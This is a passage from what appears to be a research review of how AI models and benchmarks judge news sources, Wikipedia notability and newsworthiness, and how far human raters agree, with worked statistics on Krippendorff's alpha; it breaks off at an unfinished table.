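The list and NewsBench rate the publisher differently, and neither takes into account that the article is out of date. SourceBench does, but the problem is hard to see in the article's average, because 77.9 is close to the average score of the lower-ranked systems' sources. Even if the judge considered the article now false and gave it 1 for accuracy, the total would only fall to 68.4. The page is useless to a reader who wants to know how many members the bloc has, and a minimum score for accuracy would show that better than an average.

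Some of SourceBench's metrics measure the publisher rather than the page. They are among the five metrics that don't concern content, which together carry 53% of the total weight. Any government or university site automatically gets the full 5 points for domain authority, so even a White House page defending the president's tariffs would get them.

### What SourceBench found

A selection of the results:

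| System | Relevance | Accuracy | Objectivity | Domain authority | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.92 | 4.77 | 4.55 | 4.74 | 89.1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.33 | 4.51 | 3.96 | 4.33 | 83.4 |
| Gensee | 4.44 | 4.43 | 3.90 | 4.10 | 81.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.21 | 4.22 | 3.82 | 4.08 | 81.3 |
| Google Search | 3.95 | 4.22 | 3.78 | 4.23 | 79.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.63 | 4.13 | 3.85 | 3.99 | 79.4 |
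| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 3.69 | 4.08 | 3.62 | 4.18 | 78.5 |
| Tavily | 3.55 | 4.07 | 3.80 | 4.16 | 78.3 |

GPT-5 ranked first on six of the eight metrics but only sixth on relevance, so it seems to have selected authoritative pages over ones that answered the question more directly. Google's top five results did better overall than any of the three Gemini models. The bottom seven systems are within two points of each other, and another 100 questions could easily change their order.

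Jin and colleagues conclude that source quality strongly affects answer quality, because systems with better sources tended to get more multi-step factual questions right. The correlation between the two scores is about 0.77 across the nine systems they compared, but only about 0.30 without GPT-5. GPT-4o ranked fourth of all 12 systems on source quality but last of the nine on answers. A capable model may also choose better sources and write better answers without one causing the other.

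They tested this more directly by giving the search tools Gensee and Tavily to two DeepSeek models, one with step-by-step reasoning and one without. The non-reasoning model scored 76.0 for sources with Gensee, and the reasoning model scored 75.8 with Tavily. Jin and colleagues take this as a sign that good search can replace and even outperform reasoning. But the gap is only 0.2 points, and applying SourceBench's formula to the published averages reverses it, giving 85.4 for the first pair and 85.6 for the second. It is clearer that Gensee helped the non-reasoning model a lot and didn't help the reasoning model. One of the paper's authors is affiliated with GenseeAI, which makes Gensee.

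### How models judge sources

Chatbots with web search also have to decide which sources to trust. *Decoding AI Judgment* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025) tested three models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1, by giving them the homepages of 2,302 news outlets and asking whether each outlet was reliable. Their answers were compared with the ratings of NewsGuard, a company whose staff rate news sites against fixed criteria. The models recognised between 85% and 97% of the outlets that NewsGuard rated unreliable. They were worse at recognising the reliable ones, and GPT-4o mini classed 33% of these as unreliable.

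Loru and colleagues also asked the models for keywords explaining their verdicts. The models gave phrases such as "local news" and "neutral language" for reliable outlets, and "conspiracy" and "sensationalism" for unreliable ones. When asked to pick the decisive terms from an unreliable outlet's homepage, they chose terms including "Trump", "Biden" and "deep state". These lists are weak evidence of how a model reached its verdict, because it may only be producing a plausible justification.

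*The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, the version the same team published in the journal PNAS in October 2025, has stronger evidence. Gemini's F1 score was 0.78 when given only an outlet's web address and 0.86 when given the homepage. GPT scored 0.77 with the address and 0.79 with the homepage. The models therefore relied largely on what they already associated with the outlet's name.

The PNAS study also had six models and a group of non-experts carry out the same structured evaluation. Sapienza University's *The illusion of judgement in Large Language Models* reports that the models' ratings resembled the experts', but that the models reached them by associating words, without critical reasoning. People use reputation too, and someone who recognises *The New York Times* doesn't need to study its homepage. This shortcut fails for new sites, and for sites like CNET whose standards have changed.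 It could also affect SourceBench, whose judge sees each page's address while rating its content and may rate a famous site as accurate without checking. Hiding the address would be an easy way to test this.

*Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings* (Yang and Menczer, 2024) audited eight models and found that the larger ones more often declined to rate an outlet because they had too little information.

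### What models believe when sources conflict

A model's stated opinion of a source may not match how it uses the source. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested this with invented facts and invented sources, so that the models couldn't fall back on anything they had learned. A model might see two tables that give different birth dates for the same fictional person, one from a civil registry and one from a social media user. If $C$ is the prompt without source names and $C'$ the prompt with them, the preference for the source of answer A is

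$$SP = P(A \mid C') - P(A \mid C)$$

If the model gives the registry's date a probability of 0.50 without the names and 0.60 with them, its preference for the registry is 0.10.

The 13 open-weight models tested typically gave the most weight to government sources, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. They also gave more weight to newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. This order is sensible for birth dates, but it would be a poor guide to a dispute about a government's own policy. Schuster and colleagues don't claim that the order is right, and they point out that powerful interests can capture institutions.

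Repetition could reverse the models' preference for the government over a social media user. When the user's table appeared twice, all 13 models switched to its answer, although no new source had confirmed it. The average shift was 30 percentage points. When two users appeared as joint sources of a single table, which is better evidence, the shift was only 6 points and the models still chose the government's answer. Telling the models to ignore repetition helped but usually wasn't enough. Retraining one small model, combined with a prompt about credibility, cut the effect by up to 79%.

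Schuster and colleagues also asked the models directly which source was more credible. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the model favoured the same source as it had in practice, but more strongly. In 38, it significantly favoured the opposite source. Ratings like those Loru and colleagues collected therefore don't always predict which source a model will follow. The models Schuster and colleagues tested were fairly small and old, and had to answer without reasoning first, so newer chatbots may well handle repetition better.

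### AI-generated pages among the citations

Being swayed by repetition matters more now that AI can easily produce many versions of the same claim. In May 2026, Allaham and Diakopoulos reported in *Synthetic Sources?* how often search-based chatbots cite pages that AI wrote. They asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment, and collected 26,266 distinct sources. They could extract the text of 19,154 of these, which they ran through Pangram, a program that detects AI writing.

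Pangram classified about 16% of those pages as AI-generated. The rates for each chatbot were:

| Chatbot | Cited sources that Pangram classified as AI-generated |
|---|---|
| Copilot | 27.8% |
| Gemini | 14.7% |
| Perplexity | 9.4% |
| ChatGPT | 7.3% |

The true figures are probably higher. Pangram made no mistakes on 200 human texts and 200 AI texts prepared by the researchers, but it missed 31% of 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-written material. If it missed the same share of the AI-generated pages among those cited, about 23% of all the cited pages were AI-generated. That is a rough upper estimate, since people may have written some of the 105 articles.

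Citations to AI-generated pages are a problem for anyone who treats a citation as independent support, because one model may be repeating another's mistake. Such pages aren't necessarily wrong, and Allaham and Diakopoulos didn't check their accuracy. One of the sites with the most AI-generated pages was factually.co, whose operators describe it as an AI research tool and admit that it isn't perfect.

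Lists of publishers would cover few of these pages, because the 25 most cited domains accounted for only 2.9% of the AI-generated sources and the chatbots cited most of the other domains just once or twice. Wikipedia's editors have deprecated Grokipedia, but they can't debate every small health or climate site.

Judging a source by its type has problems here too. Allaham and Diakopoulos count PubMed Central, the most cited domain after Wikipedia, as a government site. The US government runs it, but it archives research papers by outside scientists. Some of the AI-generated text was in the archive, and SourceBench's rule would give every paper there full marks for domain authority.

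### Whether the ratings are biased

Conservative critics say Wikipedia's list punishes outlets for their politics. The Media Research Center, an American conservative group, calls it a blacklist. Editors have deprecated several outlets that supported Donald Trump, including One America News Network and The Daily Caller. *The Times* suggested that editors had banned the *Daily Mail* because they disliked its opinions. Baigutanova and colleagues, who compared language editions, cite research that found a moderate but systematic liberal tilt in English Wikipedia's news sources.

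Defenders reply that the debates are public and that the editors also reject left-wing outlets. The editors have deprecated Occupy Democrats and The Grayzone, and they rate Daily Kos as generally unreliable. They rate *The Wall Street Journal* and *The Daily Telegraph*, both conservative in their opinion pages, as generally reliable. These examples show that politics alone doesn't determine a rating, but they don't rule out a double standard. The editors might reject more right-wing outlets because those outlets publish more falsehoods, or because the editors reject them after fewer errors. To distinguish these explanations, one would need to compare the ratings of left-wing and right-wing outlets with similar records of errors and corrections.

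Loru and colleagues came close to doing this for language models. They sampled equal numbers of outlets for each combination of political leaning and NewsGuard rating. Among outlets that NewsGuard rated reliable, all three models were much more likely to rate the right-leaning ones unreliable. This suggests that the models use right-wing politics as a sign of unreliability, which is unfair to careful right-wing outlets even if right-wing outlets are less reliable on average. The result depends on NewsGuard's ratings being fair. Baigutanova and colleagues mention a study in which different experts' ratings of news sites largely agreed, which is some reassurance, though experts can share a bias.

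The charge of regional bias is harder to assess. English Wikipedia's editors have deprecated Chinese, Russian and Iranian state media, and research cited by Baigutanova and colleagues found that Wikipedia's references to scholarship favour authors in English-speaking countries. A list written by English speakers may undervalue outlets they can't read. Russian Wikipedia often cites lenta.ru, but its editors may have few independent outlets to choose from, so this doesn't show that English Wikipedia's editors were wrong to reject the site.

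Evaluators could use each language's own list instead, but the Russian one has only 60 domains. Local editors' choices also aren't always better. Persian Wikipedia, for example, relies heavily on Iranian state media.

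## How models are tested on what is notable or newsworthy

Wikipedia's editors also use their judgments of sources to decide which subjects get an article. A model that writes an encyclopedia has to make the same decision. Many of the articles in LLMPEDIA, an encyclopedia that models wrote from memory, are on subjects that Wikipedia doesn't cover. Some of those subjects may deserve a Wikipedia article that nobody has written yet, and others may be too obscure for any encyclopedia, but checking the claims in the articles can't show which are which.

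Researchers have tested models on notability and newsworthiness much less than on sources and neutrality. In most tests based on Wikipedia, a model predicts how an argument between editors ended, which is not the same as judging whether the subject is notable. Two studies of newsworthiness compared models with people on 75 leads and 30 articles, far less material than the main studies of neutrality used.

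### Fact or decision

On one view, notability is a fact about what has been published, so a model could establish it by searching. A *notability quiz* for Wikipedia editors supports this view. It describes a draft article about a company called Acme and asks whether the draft's sources show that Acme is notable. Each source has to pass four tests:

| Source | Significant coverage | Independent | Reliable | Secondary |
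|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence in a *New York Times* article about another company | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Profile on a Forbes blog | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Review on a technology blog | Yes | Doubtful | No | Yes |

None of these sources meets all four criteria, so none counts. A model that can read the pages and find out who paid for them could reach the same conclusion without relying on anyone's opinion.

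On the other view, editors decide notability by discussion. Even good coverage doesn't guarantee an article, and Wikipedia's notability guideline lets editors cover related subjects in a single article. Editors also disagree about how much detail a source needs, as Wikipedia's essay *What is significant coverage?* acknowledges.

Each view seems right about part of the process. Whether a company sponsored its own profile is a question of fact. But if two newspapers have written at length about a village festival, editors could give the festival its own article or a paragraph in the article on the village, and more searching would not show which is correct.

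### How a deletion discussion becomes test data

Any Wikipedia editor can nominate an article for deletion. For seven days, others comment, often starting with a bolded verdict such as "keep", "delete", "merge" or "redirect" and then giving their reasons. Under Wikipedia's guide to deletion, an experienced editor then decides whether the participants have reached a rough consensus and closes the discussion. If they haven't, the article stays. The closing editor doesn't have to take every comment at face value, and Wikipedia's essay on arguments to avoid in deletion discussions lists reasons editors generally find unconvincing. In 2021, editors nominated about 20,000 English Wikipedia articles for deletion. They deleted about 60% of these and kept about 25%.

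Researchers turn a Wikipedia deletion discussion into a test item by removing the closing decision and using it as the gold label. The main datasets use the discussions rather than the articles because discussions stay public, while deleted articles disappear from public view and leave only a log entry. To collect articles for *Investigating Deletion in Wikipedia* (2013), Bluma Gelley had to check the list of candidates for fast deletion about every 12 minutes and copy the articles before they were deleted.

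### Predicting stances and outcomes

Kaffee, Arora and Augenstein (2023), in *Why Should This Article Be Deleted?*, collected individual comments that cite a policy or guideline: 437,770 in English, 8,637 in German and 930 in Turkish. They removed the verdict and the name of the policy from each comment, then trained models to recover both. The best models predicted the verdict with a macro F1 of 0.80 in English, but only 0.51 in German and 0.54 in Turkish, where they had far fewer examples.

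The best English model chose the correct policy 77% of the time, but a model that always answered "notability" would be right 55% of the time. A person who tried the task on 100 comments also scored 55%. The person had to choose from 94 policies, some of which overlap, so the wrong answers may often have been reasonable.

Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke (2024), in *WiDe-analysis*, tested predictions of the outcome of whole discussions. They gathered 18,528 English discussions from January 2023 to July 2024, with eight possible outcomes. They trained some models on these discussions and gave general-purpose models only instructions, with or without a few examples. A selection of the results, with a baseline calculated from the number of discussions with each outcome:

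| Model | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa Large, trained on discussions | 79% | 0.58 |
| RoBERTa Large, with bold verdicts hidden | 73% | 0.52 |
| GPT-4o, with examples | 77% | 0.45 |
| GPT-4o, without examples | 76% | 0.40 |
| Llama 3 8B, with examples | 75% | 0.35 |
| Always answering "delete" | 54% | 0.09 |

RoBERTa and GPT-4o differ by only two points in accuracy, though Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke take the gap between them as a sign that the task needs specially trained models. The gap in macro F1 is larger because of the rare outcomes, several of which are procedural. For example, "withdrawn" means the nominator gave up, while "speedy keep" means the discussion met certain conditions for ending early. A model can confuse these with an ordinary "keep" and still be right that the article survived. RoBERTa's F1 was 0.90 for "delete" but only 0.34 for "no consensus".

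*Wikipedia is Not a Dictionary, Delete!* (Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke, 2025) extends the same researchers' work to other languages and projects. It adds 3,274 discussions from Spanish Wikipedia and 392 from Greek Wikipedia. With the verdicts visible, the best F1 scores were 0.65 in English, 0.90 in Spanish and 0.81 in Greek. The scores aren't directly comparable, because the English test had eight possible outcomes, the Spanish four and the Greek three. The full collection has nearly 380,000 discussions, but about 94% concern entries in Wikidata, a database of facts, and can be as short as a complaint about vandalism.

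Han, Xiong and Ma (2026), in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a much newer model than those above. For each of 250 English deletion discussions, they wrote two statements, one giving the true outcome and one giving a wrong outcome picked at random from keep, delete, merge and redirect. The model had to label each statement true or false, and it labelled 97.4% of the 500 correctly.

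This task was easier than predicting one of eight outcomes because guessing would score 50% and "no consensus", one of the hardest outcomes for RoBERTa, wasn't included. The discussions come from a collection published in 2019, so the model may have seen some of the outcomes in training. Han and colleagues removed announcements of the result, but they don't mention removing the verdicts in individual comments.

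### Why the discussion gives the answer away

The same model scored between 58% and 77% on the five other kinds of debate that Han and colleagues tested, including formal debates and Supreme Court cases. Participants' verdicts largely determine the outcome of a deletion discussion, whereas speakers' sides in a formal debate are fixed in advance, so a speaker's opposition to the motion doesn't indicate who will win.

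An editor's comment can reveal their verdict even when the bold verdict is hidden. For example, one comment in Kaffee and colleagues' dataset calls an article "blatant advertising", which implies that its writer wanted the article deleted. The person who read 100 comments with the verdicts removed correctly identified 88% of the verdicts. RoBERTa lost only six points of accuracy when the verdicts were hidden, but its F1 for "keep" fell from 0.72 to 0.51, possibly because editors who want to keep an article are less blunt about it.

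The participants have often also done the difficult work of finding and assessing sources. For example, someone may have found three newspaper articles and explained that two of them repeat a press release. A model that reads this comment doesn't have to do either. And if all the participants overlooked a book about the subject, a model that agrees with them is still marked right. A score of 97% therefore shows that the model can follow an argument between editors, but gives little evidence of whether it could judge a subject by itself.

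### What the outcomes leave out

Most deleted articles never reach a discussion. Gelley describes three routes to deletion. Administrators can delete an obviously unsuitable article at once, an editor can propose a deletion that takes effect if nobody objects within seven days, and the remaining cases go to discussion. About a fifth of new articles were deleted within a week, mostly by the fastest route. The discussions therefore exclude most of the clearly unsuitable articles, as well as the clearly suitable ones that nobody would nominate. A model trained or tested only on discussions is mostly limited to disputed cases, and its accuracy on them may not carry over to an ordinary list of subjects.

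The outcome can also depend more on the state of the article than on its subject. Gelley compared 2,496 articles that administrators had deleted through Wikipedia's fastest deletion process in late 2011 with 1,386 similar articles that survived. Of the deleted articles, 77% had no references, compared with 44% of the others, and 76% were created by people who had joined Wikipedia that same day, compared with 22%. Gelley concluded that many of the deletions were correct, which is plausible, but an article without references can still be about a well-documented subject. Nearly half of the deleted articles were nominated for deletion within ten minutes, which left little time to add references. A model given such articles could predict deletion fairly well just by recognizing beginners' work.

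The result of a discussion depends partly on who takes part. In *Closing AFDs*, a guide to closing these discussions, the Wikipedia editor Spartaz warns that listing an article for rescue tends to attract people who generally vote to keep. Articles about national disputes attract participants from the countries concerned. Earlier research that Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke summarised in 2024 found that the first few votes strongly predict the outcome. Later voters may be following the early ones, or everyone may be reading the same article and independently reaching the same conclusion.

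Uneven coverage of people and places affects the labels too. In June 2024, about 20% of the biographies on English Wikipedia were of women. This could be because editors judge women's articles more harshly, because newspapers and books have written less about women, or because volunteers have started fewer articles about them. To find out whether editors' decisions are biased, researchers would have to compare the outcomes for men and women with similar coverage.

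The same problem arises with regions. A scientist in a country with few newspapers could fail Wikipedia's notability guideline while an equally important scientist elsewhere passes, even if editors apply the guideline perfectly. A benchmark that treats editors' decisions as correct would reward a model for reproducing this gap. That is appropriate if the benchmark is meant to test how well a model predicts what Wikipedia will do, but not if it is meant to test how well a model decides what an encyclopedia ought to cover.

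### What a direct test would ask

A direct test would give the model a subject and its sources, but neither the discussion nor the article. It could work like this:

1. Give the model the subject's name, a short description and a date. Use subjects that became prominent after the model's training ended, so that it can't remember whether Wikipedia has an article.
2. Supply a fixed set of sources, or let the model search for pages published before that date. The fixed set tests only judgment, while searching also tests whether the model can find the coverage.
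3. For each source, ask whether the coverage is significant, independent, reliable and secondary, as in the Acme quiz.
4. Ask whether the sources together justify presuming that the subject is notable.
5. Ask whether the subject should have its own article or a place in another one, and how likely editors are to agree.

Several editors would label the sources independently. The subjects would include obvious and disputed cases from many countries. For the last step, predicting whether editors would keep an article, a single outcome is a poor gold label because a different group of editors might have decided otherwise. It would be better to compare the model's probabilities with editors' decisions across many subjects. If the model gives each of 100 articles a 70% chance of being kept, editors should keep about 70.

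Such a test would also help settle whether notability is a fact or a decision. It would be mostly right to call it a fact if the answers about sources nearly always determined the outcome, and a decision if editors agreed about the sources but often disagreed about the article. None of the datasets above can distinguish these cases, because none includes labels for the sources.

A model that searches for coverage and finds none may have missed a printed book or a newspaper in another language, so the scoring should separate failures to find a source from errors in judging one.

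### Filtering leads for a reporter

Newsworthiness is a judgment about what deserves attention now, and no guideline defines it as closely as Wikipedia's guideline defines notability. *LLM-Assisted News Discovery in High-Volume Information Streams* (Hagar, Silver and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could filter leads for a reporter who covers the use of generative AI in newsrooms. The models had to list each use of AI that an article mentioned and rate its newsworthiness from 1 to 5. The prompt named four criteria: relevance to current issues, the number of people affected, potential for controversy, and whether a general audience could understand it, with the last criterion counted double.

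Three of the researchers found 75 uses of AI in 20 articles. OpenAI's o3 found 72 of them and added seven wrong ones, for an F1 score of 0.94. This score measures how well the model extracted information, not how well it judged what was newsworthy.

The ratings were much less accurate. Across five OpenAI models, between 14% and 46% of the ratings exactly matched the researchers' average, and between 72% and 92% came within one point. Coming within one point isn't difficult on a five-point scale, since someone who always answered 3 would be that close to any rating from 2 to 4. A stricter measure compares the model's errors with those of a constant guess. If $y_i$ is the human rating of item $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ the model's rating and $\bar{y}$ the average human rating, then

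$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

A perfect model scores 1, and one that gives every item the average rating scores 0. All five models scored below 0, from −0.81 for o4-mini to −3.61 for GPT-4.1, so always giving the average rating would have produced smaller squared errors. The models' ratings rose and fell somewhat with the researchers' (the correlations were between 0.23 and 0.52), but the models rated most items too highly. The researchers also agreed poorly with one another, which limits how well any model could have done.

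Hagar and colleagues then ran o3 on live news for a week. It processed 89 articles and extracted 274 uses of AI, and the reporter, who was one of the researchers, checked 20. The model's rating was within one point of the reporter's for 47% of the items compared, down from 86% in the earlier test. The reporter also gave at least 4 to half of the leads the model rated 4 or higher, and the model missed half of the reporter's top choices.

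The model overrated vague but exciting ideas, such as "AI-driven investigative tools", which the reporter wouldn't pursue without concrete details. It underrated technically ordinary tools that had changed how a newsroom worked. Four of the 20 leads were duplicates because the model processed each article separately and couldn't detect when two covered the same thing.

The filter was still somewhat useful. Three of the leads were new to the reporter and rated highly by both, and a daily run cost about 15 cents. But the test covered only 20 leads and one reporter, so the percentages could easily change in another week. Newer models may also do better.

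### Editors' choices as labels

*Public Service Algorithm* (Mel and Noir, 2025), a study from the European Broadcasting Union, used a larger panel. It recruited 30 editors from public broadcasters to rate 30 randomly chosen news articles on four criteria: in-depth analysis, diversity (new voices from under-reported communities), relevance across borders, and forward-looking approaches to problems. Of these editors, 27 took part, though many didn't rate every article. Eight models, including GPT-4o and versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen, rated the same articles.

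Mel and Noir then compared the five articles that the editors rated highest on average with each model's top five. Qwen and Mistral NeMo each picked four of the editors' five. (The paper gives this overlap as 75%, but four out of five is 80%.) GPT-4o picked three, and three models picked only two. Five articles chosen at random would have an average of 0.83 articles in common with the editors' five, so even the weakest models did better than chance.

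The models' scores were closest to the editors' for in-depth analysis, although the models sometimes overrated short or simply structured articles. The models tended to score diversity lower than the editors did, and some also gave lower scores for forward-looking approaches. Mel and Noir suggest that the models missed these qualities when the text didn't state them outright. But the models also had longer instructions, with examples, so the two groups may not have applied quite the same standard. Individual editors' average diversity scores ranged from 0.18 to 3.2.

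The four criteria describe what public broadcasters want to promote, which is only part of what makes a story newsworthy. A three-sentence report that a prime minister had resigned would lead most bulletins, but it would score poorly on depth, diversity and forward-looking approaches. Journalists may have no general standard to offer instead. At a workshop described in *Towards Real-World Validity in Generative AI Benchmarks* (2025), many found it hard to turn instinctive judgments into measurements that would apply across journalism.

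Another option is to infer the standard from what editors do. For *NewsHomepages*, Welsh, Kaz and colleagues (2025) collected 363,340 snapshots of more than 3,000 news sites' homepages and treated a story's size and position as a sign of how important the editors thought it was. They trained a small model for each of 31 outlets to predict which of two neighbouring stories the outlet had favoured. Accuracy ranged from 57% to 82% across the 13 outlets whose results they list.

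These labels are plentiful and let each outlet have its own standard. When Welsh and colleagues had the models rank other outlets' stories, the right-wing site Breitbart and the left-wing magazine *Mother Jones* had some of the most similar preferences, although they cover different topics. But a story may also get a large space on a homepage because it came with a good photograph. And a homepage shows only the stories that an outlet published, so it can't be used to test whether a model would recognise newsworthy stories that editors turned down or never noticed.

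## How far human raters agree with one another

Many of the evaluations described so far use automated judges, which researchers check by comparing their labels with people's. This comparison only makes sense if the people agree among themselves, so researchers need to measure that agreement first. If two experts apply the same rules to the same response and reach opposite verdicts, it isn't clear which one the automated judge should match.

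Agreement between human raters also affects how to interpret an automated judge's score. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) examines how models respond when users dispute their answers. The automated judge's agreement with an expert on what became of the disputed claim was only 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. But two experts reached only 0.54 with each other, so much of the disagreement was probably due to the categories.

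### Krippendorff's alpha

The obvious measure of agreement is the percentage of items that raters label the same way, but this is easy to inflate when one label is much more common than the others. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for that by comparing the disagreement that researchers observe, $D_o$, with the disagreement they would expect by chance, $D_e$. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives the general form as

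$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Suppose two raters label 100 responses as neutral or biased:

| | Rater 2: neutral | Rater 2: biased |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: neutral | 80 | 6 |
| Rater 1: biased | 6 | 8 |

They agree on 88 responses and disagree on 12, so $D_o$ is 0.12. To find $D_e$, put all 200 labels in one pile, which gives 172 "neutral" and 28 "biased", and draw two at random. The probability that they differ is

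$$D_e = \frac{2 \times 172 \times 28}{200 \times 199} \approx 0.242$$

and therefore

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{0.12}{0.242} \approx 0.50$$

Raters who assigned labels at random in these proportions would agree about 76% of the time, so 88% is only halfway between chance and perfect agreement. If the two labels had been equally common, with the raters agreeing on 44 responses for each label, the same 88% would have given an alpha of about 0.76.

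This is fair even though the two raters agreed often, because a test for bias is mainly meant to find the rare label, "biased", and they agreed poorly on it. Of the 20 responses that at least one of them called biased, they agreed on only eight.

The effect can be large. *Same question, different history* (2026) studied whom models credit when countries have rival claims. For 97.0% of responses, its two automated annotators agreed on whether the response had left out a claimant entirely. Cohen's kappa, a similar measure for two raters, was only 0.60 because such omissions were rare.

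Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters. On an ordered scale, it treats ratings of 4 and 5 as a smaller disagreement than ratings of 1 and 5. There is no natural cutoff for acceptable agreement, but Goldfarb and colleagues follow Krippendorff's guidance and aim for at least 0.67.

Agreement also depends on which items are rated. For *Poli-Bias*, two people rated 50 pairs of answers, half drawn at random and half chosen because they were disputed. Their weighted kappa was 0.81 on the random half and 0.75 on all 50 pairs.

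### Agreement among NewsBench's experts

Wilde and colleagues report alpha for each judgment that NewsBench's experts make. These figures are for held-out items, which Forum AI did not use when it wrote the rules and tuned the judges:

| Judgment | Possible labels | Alpha | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source type | Six types | 0.83 | 0.76 to 0.89 |
| Neutrality | Pass or fail | 0.72 | 0.60 to 0.83 |
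| State control | Yes or no | 0.69 | 0.52 to 0.83 |
| Political lean | Left, right or no clear lean | 0.65 | 0.51 to 0.78 |
| Claim verification | True or false | 0.39 | 0.26 to 0.51 |

Three of the five reach Forum AI's target of 0.67, but only source type exceeds it by enough to rule out chance. Agreement on state control was 0.93 on an earlier set. Few of the held-out sources were state-controlled, so a handful of disputed outlets could have lowered the held-out figure considerably.

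Surprisingly, experts agreed less about whether a claim was true than about whether an answer was neutral. Wilde and colleagues asked the experts to explain their labels and concluded from the explanations that most of the disagreement was about how strictly to apply the rule. Their example is the claim that most states openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy problem. Two experts could agree on what every government had said, but one might count a call for new permanent members as a complaint about legitimacy, while the other might require an explicit complaint. They would also need to decide how many governments to check before accepting "most".

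There are probably other reasons. NewsBench's neutrality rules come with examples of passes and failures, while the rule for claims is mostly to reserve "false" for clear contradictions. Experts checking claims also consult outside sources, so two of them may find different pages. When Song and colleagues gave three people the same search results, all three chose the same label for 82% of the claims.

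Part of the gap also comes from alpha's correction for chance agreement. About a fifth of the held-out claims were unsupported, while about 62% of the responses in the neutrality set seem to have failed, since 99 of the 159 went on to the test for political lean. If the experts used the labels in roughly those proportions, they agreed on about 80% of the claims (alpha 0.39) and about 87% of the neutrality verdicts (alpha 0.72), a much smaller gap than the one between the alphas.

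At 80% agreement, and on the same assumption, the two experts would both have called about 10 of every 100 claims false and disagreed on about 20. Since one false claim is enough to fail a whole response, the factuality scores could depend heavily on how the disputed claims are settled.

The senior expert who settles disagreements also has to choose a threshold, and Wilde and colleagues don't report whether two senior experts would choose the same one.

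Neutrality isn't always the easier judgment. Hwang and TeBlunthuis's coders agreed more about verifiability, but they didn't have to decide whether anything was true.

### How much the guidelines matter

When raters keep disagreeing, Forum AI takes this as a sign that a definition is ambiguous or that its categories divide cases in the wrong places, and rewrites the guidelines. For source type, agreement (alpha) rose from 0.74 under the first guidelines to 0.82 under the revised ones.

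Forum AI measured that improvement on the items it was using to develop the guidelines, so some of the gain could come from fitting the guidelines to those items. The 0.83 on held-out items is better evidence, because the experts who labelled them had not helped to write the guidelines. Nobody gave new experts the old guidelines, though, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

A randomised experiment on hate speech gives a clearer picture of what guidelines can do. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, divided 60 people into three groups and had all of them label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, a relative of alpha for larger groups:

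| Instructions | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Give your personal opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply the criteria for hate speech, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The short definition didn't help at all. People who received it seem to have relied on their own views, much like the people the researchers asked for an opinion. If the same is true of political bias, ratings based on a one-sentence definition of neutrality will mostly reflect what each rater already thought neutrality was.

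### When crowdworkers disagree with Wikipedia's editors

Even when raters in one group largely agree, another group may not share their judgments. Ashkinaze and colleagues tested this by asking people who weren't Wikipedia editors to compare editors' corrections of biased sentences with GPT-4's. They recruited 147 Americans through the crowdsourcing site Prolific and trained them on three examples. Participants then saw ten biased sentences, each with two corrections in random order, and weren't told which was the model's.

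The participants chose GPT-4's version as the more neutral about 70% of the time and as the more fluent 61% of the time. The preference for GPT-4 persisted when the researchers counted only the participants who had answered all three training questions correctly. It also persisted in a small follow-up that let people call the two versions equally neutral, which they did in 21% of cases.

Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest several explanations. Developers train models on human feedback to write text that people like, and GPT-4 often tidied the grammar and style while removing bias, which may have made its versions seem more neutral. It also sometimes applied the policy more thoroughly. In one version of a sentence about a wrestler, for example, it replaced "gimmick", which the editor had left in. The participants probably resembled Wikipedia's readers more than its editors, so a model could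 please readers while annoying the people who maintain the articles.

On average, 74% of participants gave the majority's answer about neutrality, which the paper describes as high agreement. About 70% would have matched the majority even if everyone had picked GPT-4's version 70% of the time, regardless of the sentence. The result is therefore good evidence that participants preferred GPT-4's style overall, but weak evidence that they agreed about particular sentences.

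The experiment also doesn't show that Wikipedia's editors as a group would have disagreed with the crowd. Each human correction came from a single editor, and other editors might have preferred GPT-4's version too. Ashkinaze and colleagues say a panel of editors would have been the ideal comparison but hard to recruit.

### Trained raters, professionals and the public

Spinde, Plank and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Media Bias Detection Using Distant Supervision With BABE*, had eight trained raters relabel 1,700 sentences from American news articles that crowdworkers had already labelled as biased or not. Agreement (alpha) was 0.21 among the crowdworkers and 0.39 among the trained raters. The crowdworkers labelled 60% of the sentences as biased, compared with 44% for the trained raters.

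The paper calls the trained raters experts, but they were master's students with at least six months' experience studying media bias. They labelled sentences independently and met weekly for the first three weeks to discuss their decisions. The researchers kept only the labels that raters could explain. An earlier poster, *Towards A Reliable Ground-Truth For Biased Language Detection* (2021), reported a similar gap, with an alpha of 0.419 for two trained annotators and between 0.10 and 0.15 for crowdworkers on two sites.

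Spinde and colleagues take the higher agreement as a sign of better labels. Training made the raters more consistent, but agreement can't show whether 44% or 60% is closer to the right answer. Some of the crowd's disagreement may also have been political. *MBIC* (2021), which describes the crowd's labels, reports that people agreed more with others who shared their ideology, especially if they were liberals.

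Professionals from different fields can disagree as well. In Bhuiyan, Zhang and colleagues' *Investigating Differences in Crowdsourced News Credibility Assessment* (2020), four groups rated the credibility of the same 50 articles about climate and the environment on a five-point scale:

| Group | Raters | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
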